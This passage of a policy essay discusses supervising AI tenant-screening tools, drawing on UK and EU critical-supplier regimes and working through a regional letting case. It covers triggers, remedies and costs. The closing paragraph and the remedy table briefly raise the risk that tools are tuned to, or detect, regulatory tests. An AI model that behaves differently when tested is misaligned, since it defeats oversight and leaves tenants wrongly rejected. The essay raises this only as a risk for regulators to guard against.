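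In the United Kingdom, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, then oversee the supplier jointly. They can gather information, assess the supplier's resilience, and make and enforce special rules, according to the government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, published by Compare the Cloud, lists requirements the regulators can impose, including testing against scenarios, reporting incidents to regulators and affected firms, and reviews by outside experts.

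The first four designations took effect in July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

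The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Its financial authorities designated 19 technology suppliers under the act that November. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the authorities consider a supplier's importance to the whole financial system, its role in essential activities and whether alternatives exist. A supplier can therefore qualify even if each of its contracts is modest. The authorities can demand information, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines.

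Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the European list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for inclusion in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, the regime's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. Foreign suppliers may also be hard to control. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' power over cloud providers could still be limited.

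Both regimes judge a supplier by its importance to all its customers together, which most AI laws fail to do. They also leave each bank responsible for managing its own suppliers, so a bank can't use a supplier's designation as a reason to stop checking it. But the regimes exist to keep services running, so a model that wrongly turned away the same customers at every bank could satisfy the resilience rules if it never went offline. An AI regulator that copied them would have to add a duty to find and correct shared errors, which is only a proposal. The basic method is already used for cloud services, but not for long enough to show whether it reduces failures.

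The British designation process is also slow. The FCA dates the consultation to December 2023, more than two and a half years before the first designations took effect. Each new recommendation may take another six months to process, according to HM Treasury (2024). AI companies can replace a model several times in that period, so a review could be out of date before it ended.

The best approach is to designate companies, which outlast individual versions of their systems, and to set conditions on results, which apply to any version. Once a regulator has a set of test cases, a supplier can run each new version through them before releasing it to customers. This works for errors that appear in a single decision, but works badly for harm that takes months to develop, because a short test cannot reproduce months of use.

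### What should open a review

Officials use a trigger to decide when to look more closely at a product. Meeting the trigger should not by itself lead to restrictions, since some products that meet it will turn out to be harmless. Market data can reveal a possible problem before it does any damage, whereas complaints usually arrive after people have suffered.

| Trigger | Advantage | What it can miss | Record so far |
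|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Easy to count | A tool with few users that ranks many people | Tried for AI: a model's business users count under the EU AI Act |
| Share of a market on one base model | Gives early warning | Faults that different models share | Tried elsewhere in a looser form, for suppliers to finance; only proposed for base models |
| Rise in similar complaints | Reflects real experience | Harm that people can't see, or that is high but steady | Tried elsewhere: trend reports on medical devices |
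| Fixed calendar | Nobody has to notice a problem first | Anything that happens between reviews | Tried for AI: yearly review of the EU's high-risk list |

Reviewing on a fixed calendar also makes it harder for companies to stay below a threshold through a single argument over definitions. The European Securities and Markets Authority checks every year whether companies that report market data are large enough for it to supervise. In November 2026 it found that ten still were, according to EconoTimes' *ESMA Continues EU Supervision of 10 Data Reporting Services Providers* (2026).

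Setting a trigger based on market share takes some calculation, because the danger grows much faster than the share. Suppose that every letting tool on one base model rejects suitable applicants with irregular incomes, while tools on other models reject them 20% of the time. If the faulty model serves a share *s* of the agencies, and an applicant tries ten agencies at random, the chance that all ten reject her is

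(s + 0.2(1 − s))¹⁰.

The 400 agencies receive 100,000 suitable applications a year. If each person applies ten times, the applications come from 10,000 people. Suppose 8% of these people, or 800, have irregular incomes.

| Agencies using the faulty model | Chance that all ten reject her | People rejected by all ten each year |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.05% | Fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 60% | 2.1% | 17 |
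| 80% | 17% | 140 |
| 100% | 100% | 800 |

A trigger at a 60% share would give officials time to act before the chance of universal rejection climbs steeply. It would be too high for people who can manage only five applications, because their chance of being rejected everywhere is already about 15% at that share. It would also fail if the other models had the same fault, which is quite possible because Kim, Garg and colleagues often found models from different companies making the same errors. Regularly scheduled reviews are therefore a sensible second trigger.

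### Choosing a remedy

The benefits of AI tools accumulate as well as their harms. If AI tools used to let homes make fewer mistakes than the staff they replace, removing them may leave tenants worse off. Officials should assess benefits and harms together and start with the remedy that reduces the harm while sacrificing the least benefit. Nelson cites a similar rule from risk analysts, who would ask how important each source of risk is, how much addressing it would help, and what the drawbacks would be, including delay.

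| Remedy | When it works best | Main weakness | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | Suppliers can correct the fault | Suppliers may tune their tools to the test | Tried elsewhere: American class permits |
| Diversity of suppliers | Models fail on different people | Some customers may get a worse model | Urged elsewhere, for cloud services; only proposed for errors of judgement |
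| A route to human decision | People know that a tool turned them down | Takes staff time | Tried for AI: European data protection law |
| A pause on new deployments | Use is still growing | Leaves existing deployments alone | Tried for AI: Stack Overflow's ban was a stricter version |
| A cap on the total | Officials can measure the harm | Latecomers may lose out | Tried elsewhere: pollution limits |

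Conditions that apply to every deployment usually preserve the most benefit, because they remove the fault and let people keep the tool. They work only if somebody knows how to correct the fault.

Diversifying suppliers does not always help as much as people expect. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, are under pressure to use more than one cloud supplier. A second supplier helps with outages but less with AI models' errors of judgement, because the models may misjudge the same people and each alternative may be less accurate than the market leader. If the leading tool for screening rental applications wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applications and its replacement rejects 25%, switching leads to five more wrongful rejections for every hundred suitable applications.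 Regulators should test for shared errors before they tell anyone to switch.

The option to request a human decision is little use to a tenant who never learns that a tool rejected her, and staff who have seen the tool's ranking may simply repeat it. An agency could avoid both problems by having staff check a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the ranking.

A pause is most useful early, when officials suspect a fault and few people depend on the tool. A cap requires a reliable measure of harm and an agreed way to divide up the harm it allows, so it is better kept for faults that suppliers can't or won't correct.

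Kolt proposes that regulators use several strategies that are unlikely to fail at the same time, and keep testing new ones. This fits Nelson's account of "single action bias", the tendency of decision-makers to worry less once they have taken one step, even if the problem needs several. A regulator can guard against this bias by deciding in advance when it will review its first step and what it will do next if that step fails. It is better to tell companies about this plan at the start, because they tend to see later changes as unfair if they thought the matter was settled.

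### Getting the authorities to work together

Supervision of the letting tools is split between several authorities, so each may do nothing because it expects another to act. Nelson notes that some overlap is still useful, since one authority may keep going when another loses interest.

The lightest option is a forum, which can spread knowledge but can't order anyone to fix a model. For example, in 2025 the Bank of England and the FCA set up an AI Consortium in which regulators and companies discuss AI in finance, including the risks of relying on a few model providers. It meets quarterly, and the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) state that its discussions don't indicate future policy.

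The three British regulators go further and supervise jointly. They have also signed an agreement with their European counterparts to cooperate on critical suppliers. Such agreements take a lot of effort to maintain, and Nelson quotes scholars who advise public managers to avoid collaboration unless they have to. For letting, it would probably be enough to have one lead authority and a written agreement that sets out who receives the suppliers' lists, who can order a correction and how quickly the others must reply. Governments have tried joint supervision elsewhere, but such an agreement for letting tools is only a proposal.

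The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is deepening connections across finance through shared technologies and providers. Letting agencies have similar connections but no equivalent of the Bank to watch for them, so the first task is to make someone responsible for monitoring them.

### The letting review from sample to decision

Suppose the region's housing authority leads the review. Its indicator is the number of suitable people whom all ten agencies reject each year. For a baseline, it asks letting staff from several agencies to judge 1,000 invented applications by hand, all from suitable people and 80 of them from people with irregular incomes. The staff wrongly reject 25% overall and 60% of those with irregular incomes. If staff at different agencies err independently, all ten agencies would reject about five suitable people a year. The authority sets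 the limit at 20, a political choice that allows some increase in return for the tools' benefits.

The five suppliers send in their lists. Four of them, with 320 agencies between them, use the same base model. The fifth serves the remaining 80 agencies with versions built on the other two models. One model therefore has 80% of the market, above the trigger of 60%.

The other triggers would have done worse. A count of the model's business users would have shown only the four suppliers. If one in twenty of the people rejected everywhere complained, the authority would receive seven complaints a year and might easily ignore them. A review every two years would have found the problem, but on average a year later.

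The authority chooses 60 agencies at random and runs the same 1,000 applications through each agency's tool. Each tool rejects about 200, as its supplier had reported. But the 48 tools on the common model all reject the same 80 people, the ones with irregular incomes. With the common model at 80% of the market, about 140 people a year are rejected by every agency they try, seven times the limit. The true figure would be higher if people can only use agencies in their own town and those agencies all share a supplier.

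The tools also make 5,000 fewer wrongful rejections a year than the staff did, so the authority wants to keep them. A pause would achieve nothing, because every agency already has a tool. The authority could make 80 agencies switch to another model, cutting the common model's share to 60%. If the replacement wrongly rejects 25% of suitable applicants, the number rejected everywhere would fall to about 20, but total wrongful rejections would rise by 1,000 a year.

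As a remedy, the authority chooses a common condition. Within six months, each of the four suppliers must ensure that its tool rejects no more than 10 of the applications that most of the sampled tools reject. That number comes from the limit. If 10 applications in 1,000 still fail throughout the common model, about 17 people a year will be rejected everywhere. Suppliers must also keep their tools' overall error rate at or below 20%, so that they don't reduce shared rejections by making more errors overall.

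Meanwhile, agencies phone a random 10% of the people the tool has rejected. If staff judge them as they did in the baseline test, this lowers the yearly rate from 140 to about 93.

The costs might be as follows.

| Who pays | For what | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The authority | Test applications, testing and a follow-up survey | €60,000 |
| Four suppliers | Corrections, at €40,000 each | €160,000 |
| 400 agencies | 10,000 phone calls of ten minutes, at €24 an hour | €40,000 |
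| Total | | €260,000 |

Each agency spends about €100 on calls. If its supplier passes on the whole cost of the correction, the agency may pay up to €500 more. If the number of people rejected everywhere falls from 140 to 17, the review costs roughly €2,100 for each person it helps in the first full year, and much less after that.

After six months, the authority repeats the test with applications the suppliers haven't seen. If a supplier fails, the authority limits the common model to 60% of agencies, as it announced at the start. Every later version has to pass the test before customers receive it.

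A tool could pass without tenants being any better off, so the authority also follows 200 volunteers with irregular incomes and 200 with regular incomes, all able to afford the rent, as each applies to ten agencies. Before the correction, about 35 of the first group would have heard from none of the ten, compared with almost none of the second group. The authority watches the gap between the groups because a shortage of homes would affect both. If the tools pass but the gap remains, the authority has probably misjudged the cause. Staff may be passing over applicants with irregular incomes after the tool has ranked them fairly, or suppliers may have built their tools to detect tests.
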